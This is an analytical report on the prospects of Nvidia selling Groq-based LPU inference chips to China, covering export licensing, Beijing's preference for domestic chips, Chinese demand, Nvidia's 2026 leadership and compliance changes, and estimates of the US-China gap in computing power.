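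An empty office doesn't prove that anyone diverted chips. A company can keep its machines elsewhere, and there is no public evidence that New Matrix received any H200s. Reports also differ on what BIS had cleared it to do. Tom's Hardware describes both firms as buyers, while Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) reports that New Matrix had permission to assemble H200 servers. An assembler would pass the chips on to other companies, so BIS would need to check those customers too. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to enforce the licence terms. The empty office supports her at least in that someone should have visited the address.

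The Trump administration was divided over the sales. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump had three times approved curbs on Nvidia's chip sales to China and that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had stalled them. A company with a licence in November 2026 therefore had reason to wonder how long the licence would last.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

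The best-supported explanation is that Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. Lutnick gave this reason in May, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. It suited him to blame Beijing for the lack of deliveries, but the terms that The Information reported in July also support this explanation. Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should give priority to Chinese processors for inference.

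That division makes sense as industrial policy. The H200 was more useful for training than anything Chinese companies could make, particularly with Nvidia's software. Refusing it entirely would have held back Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Inference is easier to move to domestic chips, and every large order helps a Chinese manufacturer pay for its next design. If security were the only concern, there would be no obvious reason to treat the two uses so differently.

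China's government did have security suspicions. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) cites Beijing's security concerns as one cause of the delay in May. The American requirement that every H200 pass through a US laboratory on its way to China could have made these suspicions worse. However, Beijing eventually let major AI companies have some of the chips, which it would hardly have done if it thought they were compromised. Fear of depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off at any time is a more convincing explanation, and it is also part of the case for domestic chips.

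There is much less evidence that Beijing was bargaining. It could have withheld approval to get something in return, such as better chips or relief from other controls. The timing gives this some support, because Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in May while Chinese buyers were waiting, and the first deliveries followed within about two months. But no official or unnamed source has been quoted saying that Beijing used the H200 this way. Meeks called export controls a "bargaining chip" at the July hearing, but he was accusing Trump of using them in talks with China.

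None of the Chinese ministries that Reuters approached answered its questions, so all three explanations rest on outside accounts and Beijing's actions. They could all be partly true. The preference for Chinese inference chips has the most direct evidence and is the most relevant to the LPU.

### What an LPU would face

Beijing let in H200s only for a use to which LPUs are poorly suited. If the July terms still apply, a Chinese company would have to ask for an exception to buy a foreign chip that does only inference. It could argue that no Chinese processor produces answers as fast, but inference is the part of the market that Beijing most wants to reserve for Chinese firms. An LPU would therefore probably have a harder time getting Beijing's approval than the H200 did.

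Dependence on Nvidia would also be a bigger worry with the LPU than with the H200. A Chinese company that owns an H200 can run many kinds of model on it with software it already has, while an LPU owner would rely on Nvidia's compiler updates.

Beijing could also limit the LPU by counting chips, as it appears to have done with the H200, but an allowance that Chinese officials considered generous for GPUs would be small for LPUs. Ten thousand H200s fill 1,250 servers, each of which can hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. Ten thousand LPUs fill 39 racks, which together can hold only about five copies of such a model.

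In Washington, Nvidia would face the same questions about its buyers, and Congress now knows how to get the application records and publish them. Those applications ran to May, the month in which Reuters' source expected the Groq LPU to be available. AsiaOne names only the H200 and the MI325X among the chips in them, and an application for a brand-new Nvidia product would probably have attracted attention. This is weak evidence that Nvidia had not applied for the LPU by then, and it doesn't cover later months.

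The H200 also had Trump's personal backing, which he gave after meeting Xi and months of lobbying by Huang. No one has reported a similar agreement for the LPU. BIS could still approve LPU exports under the January rule, but an official who did so in the current climate would be taking a risk without the president's public support.

The LPU would avoid some of the H200's difficulties. The present 25 percent duty doesn't cover it, and Nvidia would not have to restart an old production line or find scarce HBM to make it. Smuggling would also be less of a concern. An eight-chip H200 server is useful on its own and easy to resell, which is why an unofficial market exists. A few LPUs would be almost useless for large models, and the buyer would need Nvidia's help to program them.

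A small first order would also avoid some of the trouble. Nvidia could send a few racks to one well-known company for testing without stockpiling in Hong Kong, and Beijing might tolerate a trial more readily than a large import. But about five months passed between the H200's first American licence and the first "very few" deliveries. At the same pace, the first LPU shipment would come in 2027, after the date The Information reported, unless Nvidia had applied for a licence by the summer.

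## Whether Chinese buyers would choose it, and what Nvidia wants

Even with permission from both governments, Nvidia would need customers. The Information's sources said that several Chinese companies had ordered the LPU, but none of them has publicly confirmed an order. Chinese AI companies clearly want more computing power, but it is less certain that they want LPUs, which provide very fast answers for a small number of users.

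### What Chinese AI companies are short of

In February 2025, soon after its models became famous, DeepSeek stopped selling credit for its paid developer service for almost three weeks because it didn't have enough servers. It then offered discounts of up to 75 percent for use outside busy hours, as companies do when they can't serve everyone at peak times.

The shortage of good hardware has lasted. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) said that DeepSeek still produced most of its tokens on Western chips. More than a year later, sellers in China were asking three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s.

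This kind of shortage doesn't necessarily create demand for LPUs. Patel and colleagues note that Chinese companies adapted to limited hardware by using large batches, in which each chip serves many users at once but answers each more slowly. An LPU serves fewer users at once and answers each faster, so a company that only needs more tokens would do better with H200s.

However, the buyer may not have that choice. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, and Chinese factories may not be able to fill the gap. A company that can't get another GPU at a reasonable price might accept the LPU's high cost per token and buy LPUs for its smaller models, which would free its GPUs for larger ones.

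### The Chinese chips on offer

The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line of AI processors. In September 2025 Huawei announced two versions of its next chip, the Ascend 950. It designed the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training. This split resembles Nvidia's between GPUs and LPUs, but both Huawei chips have a large memory, so either can run a big model on its own.

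The table uses figures that the manufacturers announced or showed publicly. The last column is the number of chips needed to hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, not counting working memory.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Availability | Chips for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | In volume since 2025 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Planned for early 2026 | 8 |
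| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | Planned for late 2026 | 7 |
| Alibaba PPU | 96 GB | Not published | In use by September 2025 | 11 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | Shipments to China halted | 8 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | No known shipments to China | 2,000 |

Both versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 have a speed of one petaflop at 8 bits, slightly less than an LPU's 1.2. The big difference is in memory. With a model like Kimi K2, one 950PR could give a single user at most 50 tokens a second and one 950DT at most 125, compared with 150 for an H200.

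Less is publicly known about the other Chinese chips. Alibaba's processor, the PPU, can exchange data with neighbouring chips at 700 GB a second. Baidu announced in November 2025 that it would release the Kunlun M100, a chip for large-scale inference, in early 2026, and the M300, a more general chip, in 2027. It did not publish detailed memory figures for either. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, has also published little about its newest data-centre products, but they sell well. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier, and Patel and colleagues describe its chip as especially popular with ByteDance.

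Nvidia faces much more competition in China for inference than for training, according to The Decoder's *Beijing approves Nvidia's H200 chip sales*, which gives Baidu's chips as an example. This is true of inference as a whole, but most of the competition is over cost per token. There is little sign of competition at the speeds Nvidia designed the LPU for.

Some of the best evidence on this comes from Huawei's own engineers. In June 2025 they published results for DeepSeek R1 on the CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend 910Cs. When each user received at least 20 tokens a second, each chip working on decode produced 1,943 tokens a second in total. When the engineers raised that minimum to 67, the output per chip fell to 538.

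So Huawei could more than triple the speed, but each token then took 3.6 times as much hardware. Nvidia's headline projection for Vera Rubin with LPUs is based on 400 tokens a second per user, six times the faster of Huawei's two settings. The 950DT has only a quarter more memory bandwidth than the 910C, so it won't close that gap alone, although better software and larger groups of chips would help. For now, Huawei, Baidu, Cambricon and Alibaba all compete with the LPU on cost per token, and none has published a speed per user close to the LPU's.

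### How many chips China can make

Cheaper Chinese chips are an alternative only if a company can get enough of them. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Many of these contained TSMC-made silicon that Huawei obtained in violation of US export controls. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by the middle of 2026, but thought that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could by then make enough processors to replace it.

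They thought Huawei's main problem would be HBM, the memory an Ascend needs beside its processor. They counted 13 million stacks that China had obtained from abroad, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the US announcing controls on HBM and enforcing them. That was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, at about eight stacks each. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. On that forecast, Huawei's output would fall by more than 60 percent, although SMIC could otherwise have supported production of over 5 million chips.

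The forecast is more than a year old. The analysts, who were arguing for stricter controls, assumed that nobody would smuggle HBM into China. Ten days after they published it, Huawei announced that the Ascend 950 would use Huawei-designed memory, which could have eased the shortage considerably if production went well. There seems to be no reliable public count of Huawei's 2026 output, but the high price of H200 servers in October suggests that Chinese manufacturers had not met demand by then.

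An SRAM chip designed by a Chinese company would, like an LPU, need no HBM. If SMIC can make far more processors than CXMT can supply with HBM, China has the spare manufacturing capacity that such a chip would need.

Such a chip wouldn't require the most advanced factory either. Groq made its first LPU on a 14-nanometre process, several generations behind the best of its time, and still fitted 230 MB of SRAM on each chip. SMIC has been able to make 14-nanometre chips since 2019. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need more than 4,300 chips with that much memory, and the buyer would need the power and space to run them all. A 30-billion-parameter model would need about 130.

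There is no well-documented Chinese data-centre chip like the Groq 3. Houmo, a startup in Nanjing, builds its processors around SRAM and does some of the arithmetic inside the memory, but it aims them at laptops, robots and other devices. The compiler and the synchronised links between chips, which Groq worked on for years, are probably harder to copy than the memory. A Chinese buyer that wanted speed would therefore have no domestic equivalent today, though it might have one in a few years.

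### Who would pay for speed

In March, Huang told Stratechery that a company should not buy Groq chips if two-thirds of its customers use its service for free, because the chips add a lot of expense and take up power that could serve those users. He recommended them for businesses like Anthropic's or OpenAI's coding services, whose customers pay well and want more tokens than they can get.

By this test, many Chinese AI companies are poor prospects. The most popular Chinese chatbots are free, and their developers have also competed hard on price for paid services. Huang's advice would probably rule out an LPU for most of the traffic at ByteDance or Tencent. An LPU might still make sense for a coding product, which is a small part of their business but the one whose customers care most about delays.

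Some evidence suggests that these customers will pay more for speed. In November 2025 Moonshot offered its Kimi K2 Thinking model at two speeds. The ordinary version cost $2.50 per million output tokens and the faster one cost $8, or 3.2 times as much. Huawei needed 3.6 times as much hardware for its faster setting, so a premium of this size can roughly cover the cost of a moderate increase in speed on ordinary chips.

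An LPU service would need a much larger premium. Nvidia has not published a price for the LPX rack, but suppose it costs as much as 50 H200s and five H200s could match its total output. Each token would then cost about ten times as much in hardware. A seller would have to charge ten times the ordinary price to earn the same return, for an answer that might arrive ten or twenty times faster. A company that runs coding agents all day might accept that, particularly if its engineers are expensive, but it is hard to imagine much of the Chinese market doing so at present.

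Some companies could also buy LPUs for their own staff. Huang said he would happily pay for faster agents for Nvidia's engineers, and a Chinese developer racing to release its next model could reason the same way. This would need only a few racks, so it fits The Information's description of "small-batch shipments" better than a public service would.

Chinese buyers would probably get weaker results than Nvidia advertises, because they can't buy Vera Rubin. Huang, promoting that system, told Stratechery that Groq "couldn't deliver the results unless we paired it with Vera Rubin". Huawei can also promise to still be in the Chinese market in five years, while Nvidia denies having a version of the chip for China. A buyer would have to train people on an unfamiliar system that either government might cut off.

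The most likely customers are therefore large companies that can afford an experiment, such as ByteDance or Alibaba, or a well-funded model developer with a serious coding business. The Information's report of a few orders from such companies is believable, but demand is very unlikely to approach the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered in early 2025.

### Nvidia's case for selling to China

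If the market is this small, money alone doesn't explain why Nvidia would want to enter it. Huang has long argued that the company's presence in China matters for reasons beyond the revenue. He set out the argument at some length in the March interview with Stratechery:

1. Chinese developers are among the best in the world. Huang said that half of all AI researchers come from China, and he praised DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen for original contributions to the design of models.
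2. They release much of their work as open models, which anyone can download. Huang said no country contributes more to open-source software.
3. Because the models are open, they spread to companies in America, Europe and Southeast Asia.
4. If the developers built them on American technology, they will run well on American technology wherever they go. If they built them on Huawei's, customers abroad will have a reason to buy from Huawei.

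The argument depends on how hard it is to move software between chips. A developer who has spent months tuning a model for Nvidia's GPUs has written or borrowed a lot of code for CUDA. The most widely used platform also tends to have the most tools, tutorials and trained engineers, which attracts more users. Nvidia has benefited from this for almost twenty years. The interviewer suggested that a China with plenty of power and domestically made chips could eventually build a rival to CUDA. Huang called the question "probably the single most geopolitical strategic issue" for American technology companies.

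Huang also objects to how Washington has ranked its priorities. He divides AI into five layers (power, chips, infrastructure, models and applications) and thinks the United States should try to win each one separately. On this view, holding back chip sales to protect American model developers is a mistake, because the country may lose the chip market without keeping its lead in models.

As evidence, Huang said that since Nvidia lost the Chinese market, Huawei had had a record year and five or six Chinese AI chipmakers had gone public. Huawei also sells phones and network equipment, so we can learn little about its chip business from its total sales. The listings are better evidence, since investors would have been less keen on these companies if Nvidia were still selling freely in China.

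But Huang weakened his own case in the same answer. Asked whether he was surprised that Beijing was now obstructing him, he said he wasn't, because "China would like to have their tech stack develop". If Beijing wants Chinese companies to stop depending on Nvidia, American sales can slow the change but probably can't prevent it. Huang could fairly reply that slowing it would still be worthwhile, because Huawei's platform has fewer users while Chinese developers keep writing for CUDA.

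In May 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China's AI chip market to Huawei, according to an August Reuters report. At the time, none of the Chinese companies that Washington had cleared to buy the H200 had received any. The remark was accurate, but it also helped him politically, since the prospect of Huawei winning is his main argument for looser controls.

Nvidia lost its sales in China because of decisions in Washington and Beijing, and customers went on paying very high prices for the few H200s they could find. The remark therefore isn't evidence that Huawei had beaten Nvidia on quality, and it is compatible with Patel and colleagues' prediction that Nvidia would have almost no competition in China once Huawei ran out of foreign HBM. Nvidia could win back some customers quickly if both governments allowed it. The remark is also consistent with the reports of a Chinese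 LPU, because a company that has lost the market for GPUs has more reason to look for another product it can sell there.

### Whether an LPU would serve that strategy

An H200 serves Huang's strategy directly, since its users must write for CUDA or use software that others wrote for it. Nvidia has added the LPU to the CUDA platform too, but a routine written for a GPU won't run unchanged on an LPU, which relies on Groq's compiler. A developer who learns to prepare models for the LPU therefore gains little practice in programming Nvidia's GPUs.

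How much the LPU would do for CUDA depends on the processors beside it:

- **H200s or H20s.** The GPUs would run prefill and attention in CUDA, so the customer would have a new reason to keep them and to go on writing for them. This is the arrangement that would suit Nvidia best, but the number of buyers is limited to those who already have enough of the GPUs.
- **Huawei's or another Chinese company's chips.** The customer's engineers would write the attention routines for the Chinese chip, and Nvidia's LPU would make the combined system faster. Nvidia would earn some revenue while helping developers get used to its rival's platform.
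- **No other AI processors.** The customer would depend on Nvidia's compiler but would write very little CUDA code of its own.

The Information reported only that Nvidia had changed its software so that the LPU could run with processors available in China, and Reuters repeated this without saying whose processors they are. If they are older Nvidia GPUs, the plan fits Huang's argument well. If they include Huawei's Ascend, the plan would be a strange way to stop Huawei and would be easier to explain as an attempt to get whatever sales remained.

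The second arrangement could still help Nvidia a little, because a customer that builds its service around Nvidia's Dynamo software might find it easier to return to Nvidia's GPUs later. Huang told Stratechery that customers can use whichever pieces of Nvidia's technology they like. But Dynamo ties customers to Nvidia much less than twenty years of CUDA code does, because it is open source and they could adapt it and drop the LPU.

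Using an inference chip for this purpose is also difficult because developers make most of their choices about a model's design before and during training, with the training hardware in mind. If they train on Huawei's chips and use LPUs only to serve the finished model, the model will still suit Huawei's hardware when it spreads abroad. LPUs could shape the design if a company cared enough about fast answers to design its models to fit in SRAM, but a few small batches of LPUs wouldn't be enough to make that happen.

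The LPU would do more for Nvidia's narrower commercial aims. Each inference order Nvidia wins is one that Huawei or Cambricon doesn't get, and an LPU order would keep Nvidia's salespeople and engineers in contact with the largest Chinese customers until Nvidia could offer them something better. Nvidia has other ways to maintain that contact, such as its Vera CPU, a general-purpose processor that Reuters says it has been marketing to Chinese customers.

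### The changes at Nvidia in November

Huang's argument for selling to China became harder for Nvidia to make in the autumn. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already invited him in June to testify about export controls and Nvidia's business in China. Nvidia (2026) told Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, that he could not attend.

On 8 November, after news reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, the board opened an independent investigation. The independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, to lead it. Nvidia said the board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been harmed. The investigation is relevant to exports partly because it involves one of Nvidia's business partners. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, the reports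 concerned an executive who had worked for the partner, Megaspeed, and whom US officials reportedly suspected of spying for China, though this remains an allegation.

Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia made Colette Kress interim chief executive and named Harvey Jones the first chair of its board. John Moolenaar, who leads the House committee on China, responded that Nvidia should appoint leaders who put national security first. He said American companies should never give Chinese ones access to their most advanced chips and called on Congress to add export-control legislation to the annual defence bill, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026).

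Five days later, Kress told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China. The company also announced that its board had set up a three-director committee, chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson, to oversee national security and export controls. Nvidia said its existing security and trade-compliance teams would report directly to this committee as well as to the chief executive. The same day, the chairmen of three House committees announced that Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had agreed to transcribed interviews. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026), the chairmen said they wanted answers about Nvidia's role in "allowing dangerous PRC actors to access our most advanced chips".

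Jones had said that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that the board reversed itself within days. President Trump called for Huang's return on 22 November, and the board voted for it unanimously the next day. Nvidia said that, after hearing from senior US officials, the board was confident that Huang posed no national-security risk, and that its investigation would continue.

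Trump said that, according to the attorney general, officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. He also said that Nvidia should continue a thorough internal investigation of its compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The board had announced an investigation into the reported intelligence effort, so it is unclear whether Trump meant that one. Either way, the president supports Huang personally but has publicly told him to look harder at where Nvidia's chips go.

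On 30 November Nvidia announced a larger compliance programme. It created the post of chief compliance officer and a national-security intelligence team, and said its chief security officer would report directly to Huang. Nvidia will also require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI processors to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to BIS auditors. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but Nvidia didn't say whether it works with LPUs.

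Nvidia has announced that its chief compliance officer will report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board. A week earlier, it had said the officer would report to a committee of the board. *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* (Bonifacic, 2026) drew attention to the change. The change makes the post somewhat less independent, since Huang is the company's strongest advocate of sales to China. The directors' security committee is a more important check, provided that the trade-compliance team still reports to it directly.

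Nvidia's public position on exports has also softened. In the same announcement, it said it was confident that Congress and the administration could set appropriate limits, including which chips companies may export to "countries of concern" and how many. This doesn't contradict Huang's case for selling in China, and a company under investigation would be unwise to say anything else. But such limits would make it harder to sell an LPU that is eligible mainly because BIS measures DRAM bandwidth and not SRAM bandwidth. If Congress or BIS drew up a list of permitted chips, officials would have to decide explicitly whether to include the LPU.

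Members of Congress questioned Huang on 1 December. The published accounts concern smuggling, and there is no known mention of the LPU. Nvidia's new location checks may help it in Washington, but they could put off Chinese customers. Beijing has already questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in the H20, and a tool that reports a chip's location to American auditors would be unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

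Nvidia also has to consider its customers outside China. Martin reports that a few of them were uneasy about the security implications of the investigation and that at least one delayed a purchase. These accounts are second-hand, from companies that resell Nvidia's products, and Huang has since returned. Still, a small batch of LPUs for China would earn very little compared with Nvidia's business at home, and the directors on the new committee would have to decide whether it was worth another round of questions from Congress.

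## What the sale would do for Chinese AI

Semafor wrote in March that unnamed critics expected Nvidia's sales to speed up China's effort to catch up in AI. Many of these critics are members of Congress. Brian Mast's December 2025 bill on chip sales, the AI OVERWATCH Act, had John Moolenaar and five other Republicans as co-sponsors, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). In April, Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), with Elizabeth Warren as a co-sponsor. When Trump met Xi in September, Warren and two other leading Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim, held a news conference to pressure Trump, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

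Outside Congress, critics include the think tank IFP; FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies; and former officials such as Chris McGuire and Liza Tobin. Anthropic has been the most outspoken critic among AI companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that well-enforced controls would determine whether China could get the millions of chips it needed to keep up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls.

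These critics focus mostly on GPUs. They argue that Chinese laboratories are limited by a lack of computing power, and that exported chips ease this shortage, which leads to better models and wider use of AI.

### The argument and the replies

There is good evidence that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. FDD Action (2026) cites Chinese founders who say the shortage limits their work more than a lack of money or engineers. It also quotes Lin Junyang, one of Alibaba's AI leads, who told a conference in Beijing that the American advantage in computing power might be "one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times. In November The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Executives may exaggerate the shortage to excuse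 their weaker models, but they have said much the same for years.

However, Chinese models are very good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If Chinese developers are that close with a fraction of the computing power, a few more chips may not make much difference.

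That reply is strong, but the three-month gap doesn't show what Chinese developers could do without American chips, because they have trained on them both at home and abroad. Following is also easier than leading, since a developer who already knows that a method works can skip the failed experiments. The gap varies by skill, and in October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Finally, benchmarks measure how well a model answers, but a shortage of chips also limits how many people can use it. DeepSeek, for example, had to stop selling credit for lack of servers when its models were already famous.

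Whether exported chips ease the shortage depends on what Chinese companies would otherwise use. If each Nvidia chip replaces one from Huawei, China's computing power hardly grows and Huawei loses money it could have spent on its next design. Huang has made a similar case for selling, saying "It's a mistake to not have those researchers build AI on American technology". IFP replies that Huawei sells everything it can make, so American chips add to China's supply. The very high price of H200 servers in October supports IFP's claim.

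IFP was less accurate about Beijing. In October 2025 it predicted that China's restrictions on Nvidia chips would probably be short-lived or be narrowed, because Chinese factories couldn't meet demand. A year later, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Counting American licences therefore greatly overstates how much computing power China gains from them. Beijing is especially protective of the market for inference.

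The last step, from computing power to better models, is the hardest to measure. Companies will use many of the extra chips for chatbots, shopping recommendations and other products that do little for national power, and each doubling of computing power tends to improve a model less than one would hope. However, IFP points out that leading laboratories probably use most of their development computing on internal research rather than on training the models they release. More chips would let Chinese researchers test more ideas, though LPUs would be of limited use for this because many of those experiments involve training.

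### What an inference chip can and can't contribute

A developer that serves more users earns more money and gets more feedback on its mistakes. Faster agents also let its engineers try more approaches in a day.

IFP gave reinforcement learning as another reason to control inference chips. The model's attempts at a task are ordinary inference, and only the adjustment of its weights afterwards is training. An attempt at a hard coding task might take 100,000 tokens, which would take 33 minutes to generate at 50 tokens a second, or 29 seconds at the 3,431 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured with Gemma on the LPX. If the developer has to wait for the slowest attempts before adjusting the weights, the LPU could shorten each round considerably, although running the code the model writes also takes time.

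But a developer can usually run thousands of attempts at once, in which case total output matters more than the speed of each one. Nvidia gave a speed of 11,000 tokens a second for a rack running Gemma, which would produce about 9,500 attempts of this length a day. A handful of H200s could probably do the same. So LPUs would help researchers who want quick results from small models, but they are an expensive way to produce large amounts of training data.

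The LPU is poorly suited to ordinary training, mainly because its memory is small. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, the correction to it and several higher-precision values that are updated during training. A trillion-parameter model would need 16,000 GB before counting any working data. That would fill the memory of about 114 H200s, or of 32,000 LPUs in 125 racks.

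The LPU's fast memory wouldn't make up for this. In training, a chip processes many tokens together and uses each weight many times after reading it, so speed usually depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic. An LPU does arithmetic only about three-fifths as fast as an H200. Nvidia also sells the LPU only for inference, and a buyer would have to get Groq's compiler to schedule training, which it wasn't built for.

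LPUs could still help training indirectly by taking over inference from GPUs. The gain would be small, since a rack that does the inference work of five H200s would free only five of them for training.

### Estimates of the American lead

In the autumn of 2025, the US government was considering whether to let China buy the B30A, which would have had half the performance of Nvidia's B300. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much new computing power each country would get in 2026 with and without such sales. It converted all chips into B300 equivalents based on their TPP, which is about 60,000 for a B300.

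IFP worked out Nvidia's 2025 output from the company's revenue and chip prices. It assumed that the total stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3 times in 2026, then scaled up the result to include other American chipmakers, using Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. This gave 6.89 million B300s. For China, it averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output, 62,000 and 160,000, and added 50% for other Chinese designers, which gave 167,000.

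IFP also assumed that American buyers get three-quarters of the American-designed chips that don't go to China. With no exports and no smuggling, American buyers would receive about 5.17 million B300s, or 31 times as many as Chinese buyers would. The table gives the American lead in each of IFP's scenarios.

| IFP's scenario for 2026 | If manufacturers can make extra chips for China | If supply is fixed |
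|---|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | 31 times | 31 times |
| Exports banned, smugglers take 4 percent of American chips | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| China buys B30As equal to 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| China buys B30As equal to 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| All American chipmakers sell to China on a large scale | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

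The 26 percent in the table was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, by IFP's count. IFP's headline comparison, 31 times against less than 4, is therefore between a ban that nobody evades and a return to Nvidia's old level of business in China. Smuggling alone accounts for most of that drop. The 31 also depends on the forecast for Huawei, rising to 56 with the lower forecast and falling to 22 with the higher one.

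All these ratios describe chips acquired in a single year. For AI supercomputers already built, IFP put the American lead at about five times.

The B30A scenarios never happened, because the White House reportedly refused to allow the sale. China got the weaker H200 instead. By May 2026, BIS had approved roughly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, equivalent to about 230,000 B300s if all are counted as H200s. If they had all arrived, the lead would have fallen from 31 times to about 13 times. The 70,000 to 95,000 H200s that Nvidia probably sold in its one substantial quarter would lower it only to 27 or 28 times.

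Other assumptions are also dated. A ban without smuggling now looks purely theoretical, since Huang has acknowledged the smuggling, most recently at a televised Senate hearing on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Huawei's own memory may have raised Chinese output above the forecast, and Nvidia's more powerful Vera Rubin systems may have raised American output above it too. The DRAM shortage makes the fixed-supply column more realistic for GPUs, but the other column is the better guide for LPUs, which avoid that shortage.

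IFP's most important omission is rented computing power. It counted the chips that Chinese companies buy or smuggle, but not the large numbers they rent from data-centre companies in other countries.

### What a batch of LPUs would add

Neither news report gives the number of LPUs, so suppose Nvidia sold ten LPX racks, or 2,560 chips, to Chinese companies. The number of H200s this sale would be equivalent to depends on the measure used to compare the chips.

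| Measure | One rack, in H200s | Ten racks, in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (TPP) | 159 | 1,590 |
| Fast memory, capacity | 0.9 | 9 |
| Fast memory, bandwidth | 8,300 | 83,000 |
| Total output with Gemma 4 31B | about 5 | about 50 |

The output row is a rough estimate, and the other rows follow from the specifications. Ten racks have as much memory bandwidth as all the H200s Nvidia sold to China in its best quarter, a fact that opponents of the sale could cite. Supporters could point out that ten racks have less fast memory than ten H200s, because each rack holds 128 GB and each H200 holds 141 GB.

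Neither figure is a good guide to what a buyer could do with the rack. Most of the rack's bandwidth goes unused, and the memory figure doesn't reflect how quickly the rack answers a single user. Adding more H200s would close only part of that gap in speed. TPP falls between the two figures, but it overstates the rack's total output by a factor of about 30 and doesn't measure its speed.

Ten racks running Gemma could serve about 30 users or agents at the speed Artificial Analysis measured. A single copy of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would take up eight of the racks, and the buyer would also need GPUs beside them for attention. Ten racks would be valuable to one engineering team but would make almost no difference to China's AI industry.

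By IFP's method, ten racks equal about 420 B300s, or a quarter of one percent of its forecast for Chinese chip production. The American lead would still round to 31 times. The ten racks have less than 0.2 percent of the TPP of the H200s and AMD chips that BIS licensed, and their share of the output would be even smaller. Nvidia would have to sell about 5,500 racks, or 1.4 million LPUs, to match the TPP of those licensed chips. Under the January limit on volume, it would first have to ship 11,000 racks to American customers.

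A small sale could matter more for what it taught Chinese engineers about Groq's compiler and the links between its chips, which have no well-documented Chinese equivalent. A customer with a working rack could measure how the chips behave, see which models suit them and find out whether users will pay for the speed. That would reduce the risk for a Chinese company considering its own version. However, Nvidia has published much about the design, and a buyer wouldn't get the compiler's source code. What engineers could learn is a reason for some caution about selling even a small batch, though nobody has shown how much it would help them.

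### Other ways to get computing power

The next table compares the main routes in the same unit. The figures are rough, based on TPP, and are a poor guide to inference speed. Some chips could be counted in more than one row, since the H200s in Hong Kong were probably among those that BIS licensed.

| Source | Approximate size in B300s |
|---|---|
| Ten LPX racks | 420 |
| H200s sold to China in the quarter to October 2026 | 18,000 to 25,000 |
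| $2 billion of rented B300 servers abroad | 30,000 |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 158,000 |
| Chinese-made chips, IFP's forecast for 2026 | 167,000 |
| H200 and AMD licences to May 2026 | 230,000 |
| Smuggled chips, IFP's assumption for 2026 | 276,000 |

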